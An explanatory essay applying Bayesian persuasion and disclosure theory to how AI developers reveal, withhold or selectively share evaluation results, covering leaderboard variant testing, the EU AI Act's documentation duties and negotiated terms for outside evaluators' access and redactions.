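The difficulty comes from buyers' conflicting needs. The proof starts with a network of points and links and builds a market from it. Each point stands for both a possible state and a rare type of buyer. That buyer values the item at 1 in its own state, 0 in the states linked to it and 0.5 in all the others. A much more common type values the item at slightly more than 0.5 in every state. At a price just above 0.5, two rare types whose points are linked can't both be willing to buy after the same message.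 To find good messages, the seller therefore has to find large groups of points with no links between them, which is known to be hard.

If the seller accepts a fixed error, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, and Castiglioni and colleagues gave methods for both public and private messages in 2022. They consider only beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k for some whole number k, and show that rounding to these beliefs loses little revenue. For public messages, they then use linear programming to choose the best mix of beliefs. For private messages, the seller must also coordinate the messages across buyers, because the item can be sold only once. A developer with unlimited access to sell can skip that step and solve each customer's problem separately, but the one-buyer hardness result still applies to each problem.

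The guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest. For public messages, the formula in the 2023 paper requires k to be about 52,000 to keep the loss from rounding below 0.1 when no buyer values the item at more than 1. If a model had ten possible profiles of strengths, there would then be more than 10³⁶ beliefs to check. With two profiles, as in the coding and support example, there would be about 52,000, which an ordinary computer could check quickly.

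## Whether customers can believe a selective disclosure

In almost every example so far, the developer fixes its signalling scheme before it knows its evaluation results and then keeps to it. But a developer selling a finished model has already seen the results, and customers usually can't check whether it ever had a scheme. They should believe a recommendation only if something stops the developer from recommending every model.

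### Recommendations with nothing behind them

Economists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can check it. *The Price of Competitive Information Disclosure* (Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues, 2025) points out that nothing then stops a sender from claiming the highest possible quality, so the insurance firm ignores a "buy" message that isn't based on a rule.

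Cheap talk can still work if the developer earns the same whichever message it sends, as it did with the travel and marine insurers. It can also work if half the customers need coding and half need support, because at a price of 1 the developer earns 0.5 per customer whichever strength it announces. But if 60 percent need coding, announcing coding would bring in 0.6 and announcing support only 0.4, so the developer would always announce coding and customers would ignore the announcement. The private briefing to the retailer fails for the same reason. A retailer that believes "buy" always adds 0.45 to revenue, so the developer would always say "buy".

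Customers might think the developer is probably, but not certainly, honest. In the insurance example, suppose the developer can secretly change its message with probability f and otherwise follows its scheme. A developer that can cheat always sends "buy", so the firm receives "buy" for a share f + (1 − f)x of bad models, where x is the share the developer recommends when it follows the scheme. The limit of 2/7 now applies to this total. If f is 0.1, the developer can lower x to about 0.21 and still earn 30. If f is above 2/7, the firm ignores every recommendation and revenue falls to zero.

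In *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024) find that, in typical cases, the sender's payoff approaches what it would be with full commitment as the chance of cheating shrinks towards zero. This result doesn't require assuming that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers.

Another approach is to avoid rules that the sender would later regret. *Ex-post Individually Rational Bayesian Persuasion* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) requires that a sender who has seen the facts never has to send a message that leaves it worse off than disclosing nothing. This condition protects the sender, while Fan and Shen's similarly named ex-post condition protects the buyer.

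Their example is a credit agency that advises a lender. The agency earns nothing if the lender refuses a loan, 1 from a small loan and 10 from a huge one. The lender makes a small loan if the chance of repayment is at least 0.3 and a huge one only if repayment is certain. Half of all borrowers repay. The agency earns the most, 5 on average, by revealing everything, but it then has to report bad borrowers who would have received small loans if it had said nothing. A policy that never requires such reports earns it at most about 3.57 on average.

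Zhang and colleagues prove that the condition doesn't lower the sender's payoff in a class of trading games. It doesn't in the insurance example either, because the firm wouldn't buy without a message, so sending "do not buy" loses no sale. But the condition only compares following the rule with saying nothing. It doesn't rule out lying, and a developer with a bad model would still earn 60 from a false "buy".

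### Real results that the developer can withhold

Verifiable disclosure removes that temptation, because a developer with a bad model can't produce a good model's results. But it also makes it hard for a developer to be selective. Suppose a model's worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer can prove what it is and then set its price. If every developer kept quiet, customers would pay 0.5. Any developer whose model is worth more than 0.5 would rather prove its worth and charge that much. Customers would then pay only 0.25 for an undisclosed model, so developers with models worth between 0.25 and 0.5 would disclose too. This continues until only a developer with a worthless model has nothing to gain by disclosing.

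Economists call this process unravelling and trace it to two 1981 papers, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain the general logic in *From Design to Disclosure*. In any group of senders that the receiver can't tell apart, at least one would strictly gain by separating itself from the rest.

With one customer who buys based on a model's expected worth, unravelling doesn't reduce the developer's average revenue, because the developer can charge each model's full worth. If the customer is costly to serve, the developer earns the profit it could previously earn only with commitment.

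Unravelling can also stop early. Ali and colleagues list several obstacles from earlier work: disclosure may be costly, customers may not realise that silence suggests bad results, or they may not know whether the developer has any evidence. Even a small doubt about whether evidence exists can matter a lot. If customers in the uniform example think there is a 10 percent chance that the developer has no results, silence no longer proves that the model is bad, and developers whose models are worth less than about 0.24 do best by keeping quiet. If the chance is 50 percent, that threshold rises to about 0.41.

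Even when customers know that the developer has the results, unravelling may not start if the price is fixed and they can only buy or not buy. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) studies a sender who knows the facts and can make any true statement about them, however vague. In the earlier example, the model's worth is between 0 and 100 and the price is 60. If the developer proves only that its model is worth more than 20, the firm expects it to be worth 60 and buys. A developer whose model is worth 90 has no reason to reveal more, since it already sells at 60, and one whose model is worth 15 can't truthfully make the statement. If the developer says anything unexpected, the firm assumes the model is worth as little as the statement allows. The developer's average revenue is 48, the same as it would earn with full commitment.

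The insurance example turns out differently because its model is either good or bad. The best scheme recommends 2/7 of bad models, so a developer with a bad model must sometimes send "buy" and sometimes not. But a developer that knows its model is bad will always choose whichever true statement sells. If the firm bought after hearing "the model is good or bad", every developer with a bad model would say that, and the firm would buy too many bad models. The firm therefore buys only models that are proven good, and revenue is 18 instead of 30.

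Titova and Zhang prove that a sender can reach the full-commitment payoff in this way if and only if some optimal scheme leads to a single action at each quality and never leaves the sender worse off, at any quality, than full disclosure would. Such a scheme always exists when customers choose only whether to buy and quality varies continuously. When quality comes in many grades instead, the sender can get close to the full-commitment payoff. For example, with 100 equally likely grades and a price of 60, the developer loses at most 0.6, because the optimal scheme needs to randomize only at the cutoff grade.

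These results depend on when the developer sets its price. The private briefing to the retailer still works if the developer fixed the list price of 0.45 in advance, because it can prove to the retailer that quality is above 0.5 and tell the bank nothing. But a developer that can set the price after seeing the results, and whose model has quality above 0.75, would rather prove its quality to both customers and charge each 0.6q. Average revenue then falls from 0.675 back to 0.6.

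Customers who disclose their own needs are in a stronger position. Ali and colleagues study monopoly pricing in which the buyer has the evidence and the seller responds with a price. A buyer never gains by proving exactly what it would pay, because the seller would charge that amount, so its disclosures need not unravel. Ali and colleagues show that such a buyer can come arbitrarily close to anything it could achieve with commitment.

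For example, suppose a customer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Without disclosure, the developer charges 0.5, and on average it earns 0.25 and the customer keeps 0.125. If the customer proves only which range its value is in (0.5 to 1, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on, halving each time), the developer does best by charging the bottom of that range. Every customer then buys, and on average the developer earns 1/3 and the customer keeps 1/6.

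### Showing one passed test and hiding the rest

A developer often controls which tests it runs as well as which results it shows. Arieli and Stewart distinguish three parts of commitment, and their model keeps only the requirement that the sender can't fake results. The sender privately chooses its tests, runs as many as it can, and shows any subset of the results to a receiver who doesn't know how many tests it ran. Even so, the sender can often do as well as it would with full commitment.

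In the paper's main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. A customer who adopts it gains 1 if it is good and loses 3 if it is bad, so the customer needs to be at least 3/4 sure that it is good. The sender wants the customer to adopt it either way. With full commitment, the sender would recommend every good product and a third of the bad ones, so customers would adopt two thirds of all products.

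Without commitment, the number of tests the sender can run is random. After each test, there is a probability r that the sender can't run another. If r is 0.5, it runs one test half the time, two a quarter of the time, and so on, for an average of two. It uses the same test every time, which a good product always passes and a bad one passes with probability 0.2. If the product passes at least once, the sender shows one pass and nothing else.

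If the customer knew that there had been only one test, a pass would raise its belief from 0.5 to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 5/6. But it also has to allow for failures it can't see. A bad product fails every test with probability

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8² + 0.125 × 0.8³ + … = 2/3,

so the sender can show a pass for one bad product in three. The customer's belief after seeing a pass is therefore 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 3/4, just enough for it to adopt. This is the full-commitment outcome.

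The more tests the sender is likely to run, the harder each one has to be.

| Chance that each test is the last (r) | Average number of tests | Chance that a bad product passes one test | Belief if the customer knew of only one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

In every row, a customer who allows for hidden tests has a belief of exactly 3/4. The same method works for the insurance firm. If r is 0.5 and a bad model passes each test with probability 1/6, a single pass without hidden repeats would mean a 72 percent chance that the model is good. Hidden repeats reduce this to 60 percent, which is just enough for the firm to buy, so the developer earns 30.

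The customer doesn't need to know how many tests the sender ran, but it does need to know how likely each number is. Suppose it assumes that r is 0.5 when the sender has actually run the test ten times. A bad product then passes at least once 89 percent of the time, and a product with a pass is good with a probability of only 0.53. A customer who adopts it loses about 0.89 on average. (AI developers have done something similar by privately testing many model variants on a public leaderboard and publishing only the best score.)

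The sender must also be certain to have at least one test. A sender with no tests has to stay silent, and one whose product has failed every test can stay silent too, so silence can't lead to adoption. Arieli and Stewart show that the full-commitment outcome survives only if, at every quality level, the chance of having no test is no larger than the probability that customers reject the product under full commitment. In the adoption example, customers never reject a good product under full commitment, so any chance of having no test rules that outcome out. The adoption rate falls in proportion to that chance, so a 10 percent chance lowers it from 2/3 to 0.6.

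Their theorem covers some senders whose preferences depend on quality. Such a sender may use one of its tests to learn the truth privately and then decide which of its other results to show. But to deter unexpected disclosures, the receiver must have a response that the sender never prefers to the recommended ones. "Do not buy" is always such a response if the sender is a developer that earns a fixed price from every sale.

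The basic version of the theorem, however, lets customers believe anything after an unexpected disclosure, even one that proves the product is good, so the result may require them to ignore strong evidence. Arieli and Stewart also consider customers who must accept such proof. The adoption example still works with these customers, because a good product already sells every time and proof wouldn't increase sales. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2025), who developed a similar model independently, identify cases in which the sender can't reach the full-commitment payoff because it would gain by showing stronger evidence.

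Above all, the theorem assumes that the sender starts out knowing no more about quality than the receiver does. The sender can choose tests one at a time and learn from each result, but all of its private knowledge must come from tests that the receiver has taken into account. A developer that already has its evaluation results when it designs a demonstration for customers doesn't meet this assumption.

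### Tests chosen by a developer that knows the answer

When the sender already knows the facts, its choice of test can reveal them. In an example from the Paris School of Economics' *Informed persuasion* (2021), a drug company that knows of side effects designs a study that focuses on something else, and consumers infer from this choice that side effects may exist.

This doesn't always hurt the sender. Koessler and Skreta (2022) return to the prosecutor and the judge in *Informed Information Design*, but assume that the prosecutor already knows whether the defendant is guilty. As long as the judge can only convict or acquit, the prosecutor can still use the investigation he would choose under full commitment. The insurance example works in the same way. A developer that knows its model is bad can still offer the firm an easy test that 2/7 of bad models pass. Offering any other test would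 make the firm suspicious. A developer with a good model has no reason to offer a harder test, because good models always pass the easy one.

Revenue is therefore 30, compared with 18 when the developer can only show or withhold what it knows. The developer gains because the test result is random and the developer can't alter it. A fixed set of results has no such randomness, so a developer with a bad model would always pick the most favourable statement available.

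The scheme fails when a more confident customer buys more. Suppose a model is good with probability 0.2. A customer who is at least 1/3 sure that the model is good signs a small contract worth 2 to the developer, and one who is at least 2/3 sure signs a large contract worth 3. Koessler and Skreta use the same payoffs and thresholds for a judge who can impose a shorter or longer sentence. With full commitment, the developer would choose a test that every good model and half of the bad ones pass, sell the small contract 60 percent of the time, and earn 1.2 on average. But a developer that knows its model is good would rather prove it and earn 3 instead of 2. The best scheme that both kinds of developer will accept passes every good model and only one in eight bad ones. The developer then sells the large contract 30 percent of the time and earns 0.9 on average.

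This case probably fits customers who pay by usage better than a choice between buying and not buying does, because they can send a model more work as they come to trust it. A developer with good results then has more reason to publish them.

### What a high price tells customers

If the developer sets its price after seeing its results, the price can reveal something about them. Chen and Zhang (2019), in *Signaling by Bayesian Persuasion and Pricing Strategy*, study a seller that privately knows whether its product is of high or low quality, but not how much a particular buyer will value it. The seller chooses a price and a test together. The buyer sees the price, the test and the test result, then decides whether to buy.

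Suppose, for example, that an ordinary model's worth to a customer, v, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For a strong model, v has density 2v on the same range, so it averages 2/3. Serving a customer costs 0.2. Each developer offers a trial from which the customer learns only whether the model is worth more than some cutoff.

| Developer | Cutoff in the trial | Price | Chance of a sale | Average profit |
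|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.320 |
| Strong, if customers already knew it | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.469 |
| Strong, if it has to convince them | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.453 |

A strong developer can't signal its strength by charging 0.69 with the easier trial, because an ordinary developer would copy it to earn 0.39 instead of 0.32. With the harder trial, an ordinary developer would sell only 58 percent of the time, and copying would earn it the same 0.32 it earns without copying. The strong developer therefore discloses more, charges more and sells less than it would if customers already knew its type.

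Chen and Zhang prove that this is the only outcome left after they rule out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. Both the price and the test are necessary. If the developer could instead adjust its price after each trial result, a strong developer would disclose everything. Such a price is hard to set in practice because customers usually see their trial results in private.

Customers who are suspicious of higher prices can also end up with most of the gains. *Lemonade from Lemons* describes an equilibrium in which the seller knows whether the good has its lowest possible value and the buyer doesn't. If the buyer takes any price above that value as a sign of the worst quality, the seller may have to charge the lowest value every time, and the buyer keeps the rest of the gains. A developer with verifiable results could avoid this by showing them to customers.

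### A record of past recommendations

A developer that expects to sell many models has a reason to protect its credibility. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (Best and Quigley, 2017) analyses a seller that meets a new customer in every period. The good is worth 3 to the customer one time in three and 1 otherwise, and its price is fixed at 2. The seller earns 1 from each sale. If the seller could commit to a rule for making recommendations, it would recommend every high-quality good and half of the low-quality ones, and sell two thirds of the time. Without commitment, a seller with only one customer could not make its advice credible.

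When customers can see the seller's past messages and reviews, they can punish a bad review by ignoring the seller for a while. To deter lies, the punishment must make the seller lose at least as much as it gains from the extra sale a lie brings. The seller can still recommend some low-quality goods, but it later loses everything it gains from them. Its average payoff is at most 1/3, which is what it would earn by always telling the truth and half of what it would earn with commitment. Mistaken reviews lower the payoff further, because customers then sometimes punish an honest seller. The seller earns about 0.30 if reviews are right 90 percent of the time and 0.25 if they are right 80 percent of the time.

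Best and Quigley show that a very patient seller can do as well as it would with full commitment only if customers learn the true quality afterwards and the best scheme involves no randomness. A developer could therefore build a reputation for recommending only models worth more than 20 out of 100, but not for recommending exactly 2/7 of bad models. Titova and Zhang find a similar condition for verifiable evidence.

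Giving customers less information about a seller's past can make its recommendations more credible. Best and Quigley propose a review site that rates the seller only as good or bad. After a long period, the site checks whether the seller's recommendations fit the promised pattern overall, and downgrades the seller for a fixed time if they don't. Customers don't know when the next check is due. The seller can then include some low-quality goods in its recommendations at the promised rate with almost no punishment, and so get close to the full-commitment payoff.

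They compare this with a 2002 rule that made US brokerages publish the overall distribution of their stock recommendations. "Buy" ratings fell from 60 to 42 percent of the total, and share prices began to respond more strongly to them.

Other models of reputation are more favourable to the sender. *Marginal Reputation* (2024) considers a long-run player who might be the type that always follows its rule. It finds that reputation can support some Bayesian persuasion schemes if lying itself makes the sender slightly worse off.

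Reputation should work less well for private briefings than for public recommendations. In Best and Quigley's model, future customers can compare what the seller said with how the product turned out. If the developer tells the retailer something in confidence, later customers can't make that comparison unless the retailer reports what it heard.

### Competition between developers

Competition doesn't always lead to full disclosure. Banerjee and colleagues study several agents who each choose how much to reveal about their own quality to someone who will pick the best. Each agent can commit to a signalling scheme, and prices play no role.

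Suppose there are N agents, each good with probability 1/N. If all the others reveal their quality, the last one does better by revealing nothing. It then wins whenever the others are all bad, which happens about 37 percent of the time when N is large, whereas it is good itself with probability only 1/N. But if nobody reveals anything, an agent can win almost every time by admitting in a few cases that it is bad, which makes it look slightly better than its rivals in all the other cases.

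With two developers, each equally likely to have a good model or a bad one, Banerjee and colleagues' formula implies that each chooses a test after which the customer's estimate of the probability that its model is good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The customer picks the developer with the better result and gets a good model two thirds of the time, compared with half the time under no disclosure and three quarters of the time under full disclosure.

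With many agents, full disclosure would give the customer about 1.26 times as much value as they get in equilibrium. Banerjee and colleagues prove that this ratio never exceeds 22.19 when the agents' qualities are independent and never negative, and they find cases in which it is at least 2. If a bad choice can harm the customer, the ratio has no upper limit.

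## What developers publish, withhold and share with selected parties

Arieli and Stewart's sender runs many tests and shows customers only a passing result. AI developers have done much the same on Chatbot Arena, a website whose ranking of AI models had become the standard one by 2025. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses a statistical model to convert the votes into scores, adjusting for each opponent's strength.

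### Twenty-seven tries and one score

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited the site using records of about 2 million contests between 243 models from 42 developers. They also sampled contests from January to March 2025 to count the unreleased models that developers were testing under aliases. Meta had 27 of them just before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. The separate leaderboard for image tasks brings Meta's total to 43. The developer could choose which variant to release, and the site published only that one's score. (Several of the authors work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, as they acknowledge.)

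The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, because luck helps decide which one is highest. Singh and colleagues simulated this effect. They report in their summary of findings that ten variants raise the best score by about 100 points, but in their main text that twenty variants raise it by about 50. These figures can't both be right under the same assumptions, since twenty tries should gain more than ten. If scores follow a bell curve, the larger figure requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the smaller one about 27.

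Arena, which runs the site, replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary. It estimated that a developer testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would actually gain about 11 points.

Singh and colleagues also ran a real test, entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95 percent intervals, each score had a standard error of about 11 points. The next table shows a developer's average gain from publishing the best of several scores, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve.

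| Basis for the spread in scores | Standard deviation | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's estimate | 5 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| Noise in the scores of identical models | 11 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| Simulation, as in the main text | 27 | 41 | 54 | 60 |
| Simulation, as in the summary | 65 | 100 | 130 | 146 |

The top two rows differ less than they appear to. A standard error of 11 points corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes per model, and tripling the votes would cut it to about 6. So if the variants differed only by luck, a developer with 27 of them would gain about 10 to 20 points, far less than in the simulation.

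But variants also differ in substance. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Arena regards finding the better version as a benefit of testing, since customers then get a better model. That is reasonable if customers want what the site's voters want. An insurer that needs claims processed correctly may want something different, and it could not tell whether the developer had passed over a version that suited it better.

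Arena also argues that the luck averages out over time, because the site keeps collecting votes after release. If Arena pools old and new votes, the bias halves once there are as many new votes as old ones. Arena planned to mark a score as provisional until it had received 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. A developer that stopped at ten would avoid the label and still get more than three quarters of the gain from testing 27.

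The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was fair. Singh and colleagues describe it as an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that it had published its testing rules in March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that Arena's first public response didn't address the main issue, that developers could enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best.

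The site openly allows private tests, but customers can't discount a score properly without some idea of how many each developer ran. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. By the same calculation as in the table, the best of three identical models would gain about 9 points from luck.

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

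Outsiders rarely know how many model variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many it could have tried before its lead over a given rival stopped being convincing.

The data come from a different ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a lead that large about 0.45 percent of the time in a single try. With eleven tries, the chance of at least one such lead could be as high as 5 percent, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

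That limit is too strict if the variants resemble each other, because similar models tend to get the same questions wrong and so provide fewer chances of a lucky score. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 related variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. With the correlations they measured in public model families, the top model's lead would hold for up to 13 to 17 hidden variants. Allowing for uncertainty in their estimates lowers the limit in one of these scenarios to eight. They publish a curve for each claim instead of a verdict because the correlation in a private family is unknown.

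The figure of 27 variants comes from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and the paper gives no evidence that anyone tested that many for the leaderboard it studied. Its more important result doesn't depend on hidden testing. Even if each developer had tested only one model, 391 of the 394 comparisons between models in neighbouring ranks lacked statistical support, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. A customer choosing between neighbours on such a list should mostly ignore their order, whether or not developers selected which scores to publish.

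### What outside evaluators see

Developers also publish their own results, and usually release a report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI has a web page of safety results that it describes as only a "snapshot", according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. Outside evaluators see considerably more, on terms they negotiate with the developer.

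OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts at the time. Evaluators signed confidentiality agreements and received early versions of models along with "select evaluation results". OpenAI reviewed what they published for confidentiality and accuracy before approving it. The contracts' terms were confidential, as was anything an evaluator discovered by using an unreleased model. Payment never depended on the findings.

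In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the private negotiations who said both companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would carry secrets to rivals. The proposals in those talks were more restrictive than the public statements, and included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Another person told Reuters that information a company considers a trade secret can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

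Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to sign off new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it removed secret details and didn't want to approve whole reports.

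A week later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. The company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

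In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. The table compares some of the published terms.

| Evaluator | What it sees | What it can't publish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluators in 2025 | Early models and selected results | Anything that OpenAI hasn't approved |
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Passages that Anthropic redacts |
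| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and results | Redacted confidential information, and what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected internal evaluations | Redacted non-public information, and any results on internal-only models |

Transluce will place staff at OpenAI for six weeks without payment from the company, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report, but the public will learn nothing from the assessment about internal-only models. Transluce notes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

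Some researchers consider this a broken promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the evaluators seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the evaluators.

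*OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December, Apollo's head of research was complaining that OpenAI had interpreted the scope of its assessment as "one part of one model's training", and that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

### What redactions leave out

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first assessment under the new arrangement, estimates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and list the important evidence it wasn't able to discuss.

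Redactions are sometimes lighter. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Anthropic has also given METR fuller versions of its reports than it published. METR (2026) received the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in order to review it. For another review, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

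*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private texts of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it.

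This is selective disclosure in the ordinary sense, but it is quite different from the briefing the developer gave the retailer. METR doesn't buy anything based on what it reads, and it can tell the public that something is missing. Most of these assessments also concern whether a model is dangerous or deceptive, or how fast research is moving. An insurer that wants to know how many claims a model will get wrong still has to rely on the developer's figures or run its own tests.

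### Rivals, misuse and trade secrets

A developer may withhold results for reasons unrelated to persuading customers. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. It told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers.

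*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models the last of these motives. A laboratory finds proof that its model has a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning lets others prepare defences. But dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced models, so the warning also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is ahead. The rival may then speed up its own research.

Suppose a laboratory with such a finding is ahead 60 percent of the time, and a rival wants to speed up if it is at least 50 percent sure that the laboratory is ahead. By publishing, the laboratory gains 2 and loses an amount between 0 and 5, with every amount equally likely. If the rival speeds up, the laboratory loses 2 if it is ahead and 1 if it isn't. With these numbers, Ding's formulas imply that laboratories that are ahead publish 20 percent of their findings and the others publish 30 percent. A rival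 that sees a warning is then exactly 50 percent sure that the laboratory is ahead, and it speeds up half the time.

Paying laboratories to publish warnings also makes the rival more likely to respond by racing. If a reward raises the value of a warning from 2 to 2.4, the publication rates rise to 24 and 36 percent, but the rival now responds to 60 percent of warnings. The rival's belief after each warning stays at 50 percent, so someone who studied only the published warnings wouldn't notice the change.

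Among laboratories that have found a danger and kept quiet about it, about 63 percent are ahead, slightly more than the original 60 percent. A hidden finding is therefore weak evidence of a stronger model. In the unravelling argument, by contrast, customers take silence as a sign of poor results.

A customer who notices a gap in a system card usually can't tell whether the developer left out a low score, a dangerous capability or a detail of its training method. Unravelling therefore stops before full disclosure when developers have legitimate secrets, just as it does when customers are unsure whether the developer has any results.

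Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI kept strictly to this rule, readers wouldn't need to treat a redaction as bad news. The rule is hard to enforce when the same passage is both confidential and unfavourable, but Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the pilot.

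### Early partners and ordinary customers

Some organisations get a new model before everyone else. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted general access and started Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. OpenAI had run its own trusted-access programme for cybersecurity since February and expanded it soon after Anthropic's announcement. Ding describes both cases.

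These programmes resemble the sale by invitation that solved Fan and Shen's problem with scarce access, but the reason for the limit is different. Anthropic limited access because wide access would have helped attackers, not because it could serve only a few partners, and it didn't choose partners by what they would pay.

Anthropic published summaries of the model's benchmark scores along with its warning, but shared details of unpatched vulnerabilities only through coordinated disclosure, in which the people who can fix a flaw hear about it first. The public could therefore learn roughly how capable the model was, and early users could also try it on their own systems. If Anthropic later sold the model to everyone, the early users would already know what it was worth to them, while new customers would have to rely on the published scores or test it themselves.

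Ordinary business customers also see some documents that the public doesn't. Software suppliers, including AI developers, commonly share security audits such as SOC 2 reports with them under confidentiality agreements. These audits cover how a company protects its customers' data, not how well its model performs.

None of these arrangements involves a developer showing different results to different customers, or setting a price according to what it has disclosed. The closest match to the theory is Anthropic giving METR a fuller version of a risk report, but METR wasn't a customer. Private briefings could still happen unnoticed, because a sales presentation leaves no public record and a customer bound by a confidentiality agreement couldn't easily compare results with another.

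### How developers charge for access

Anthropic and OpenAI publish a price per token for each of their models, and anyone who opens an account can buy at that price. Developers set prices after testing their models and usually charge more for stronger ones, so the price list works a little like the graded licences in the example of the insurer and the broker. But all customers see the same prices, so a price can't depend on a private message.

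Customers who pay by the token can test a model on their own work for little money, so a developer gains little by slanting the results it shows them. Customers are more exposed to slanted results in the multi-year deals that Herrera and Kahn describe, but even there the discount depends on how much the customer commits to, not on what it has learned about the model.

Even when developers publish a price, they may cap how much each account can use, and they can reserve computing power for customers with larger contracts.

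### What the law lets developers hide

The European Union's AI Act gives some customers a right to information. Under Article 53(1)(b), a company that provides a general-purpose model must supply documentation to firms that intend to build it into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. An insurer could qualify if it built its own claims system on the model, but not if it only used a finished chatbot.

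Annex XII of the EU AI Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation that a developer must give to companies building on its model. These include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, the size of its inputs and outputs, and information about its training data, but not evaluation results. For the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, a separate annex requires the developer to document its results in detail, but for regulators to see on request. Article 53 also protects trade secrets. A developer could therefore meet the Annex XII list and still keep most of its scores private, although the general duty to explain limitations might require it to reveal a serious weakness.

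That general duty could interfere with the private briefing in the earlier example. If the bank and the retailer were both building systems on the model, and regulators decided that low quality was a limitation both companies needed to understand, the bank would be affected as if the retailer's message had leaked.

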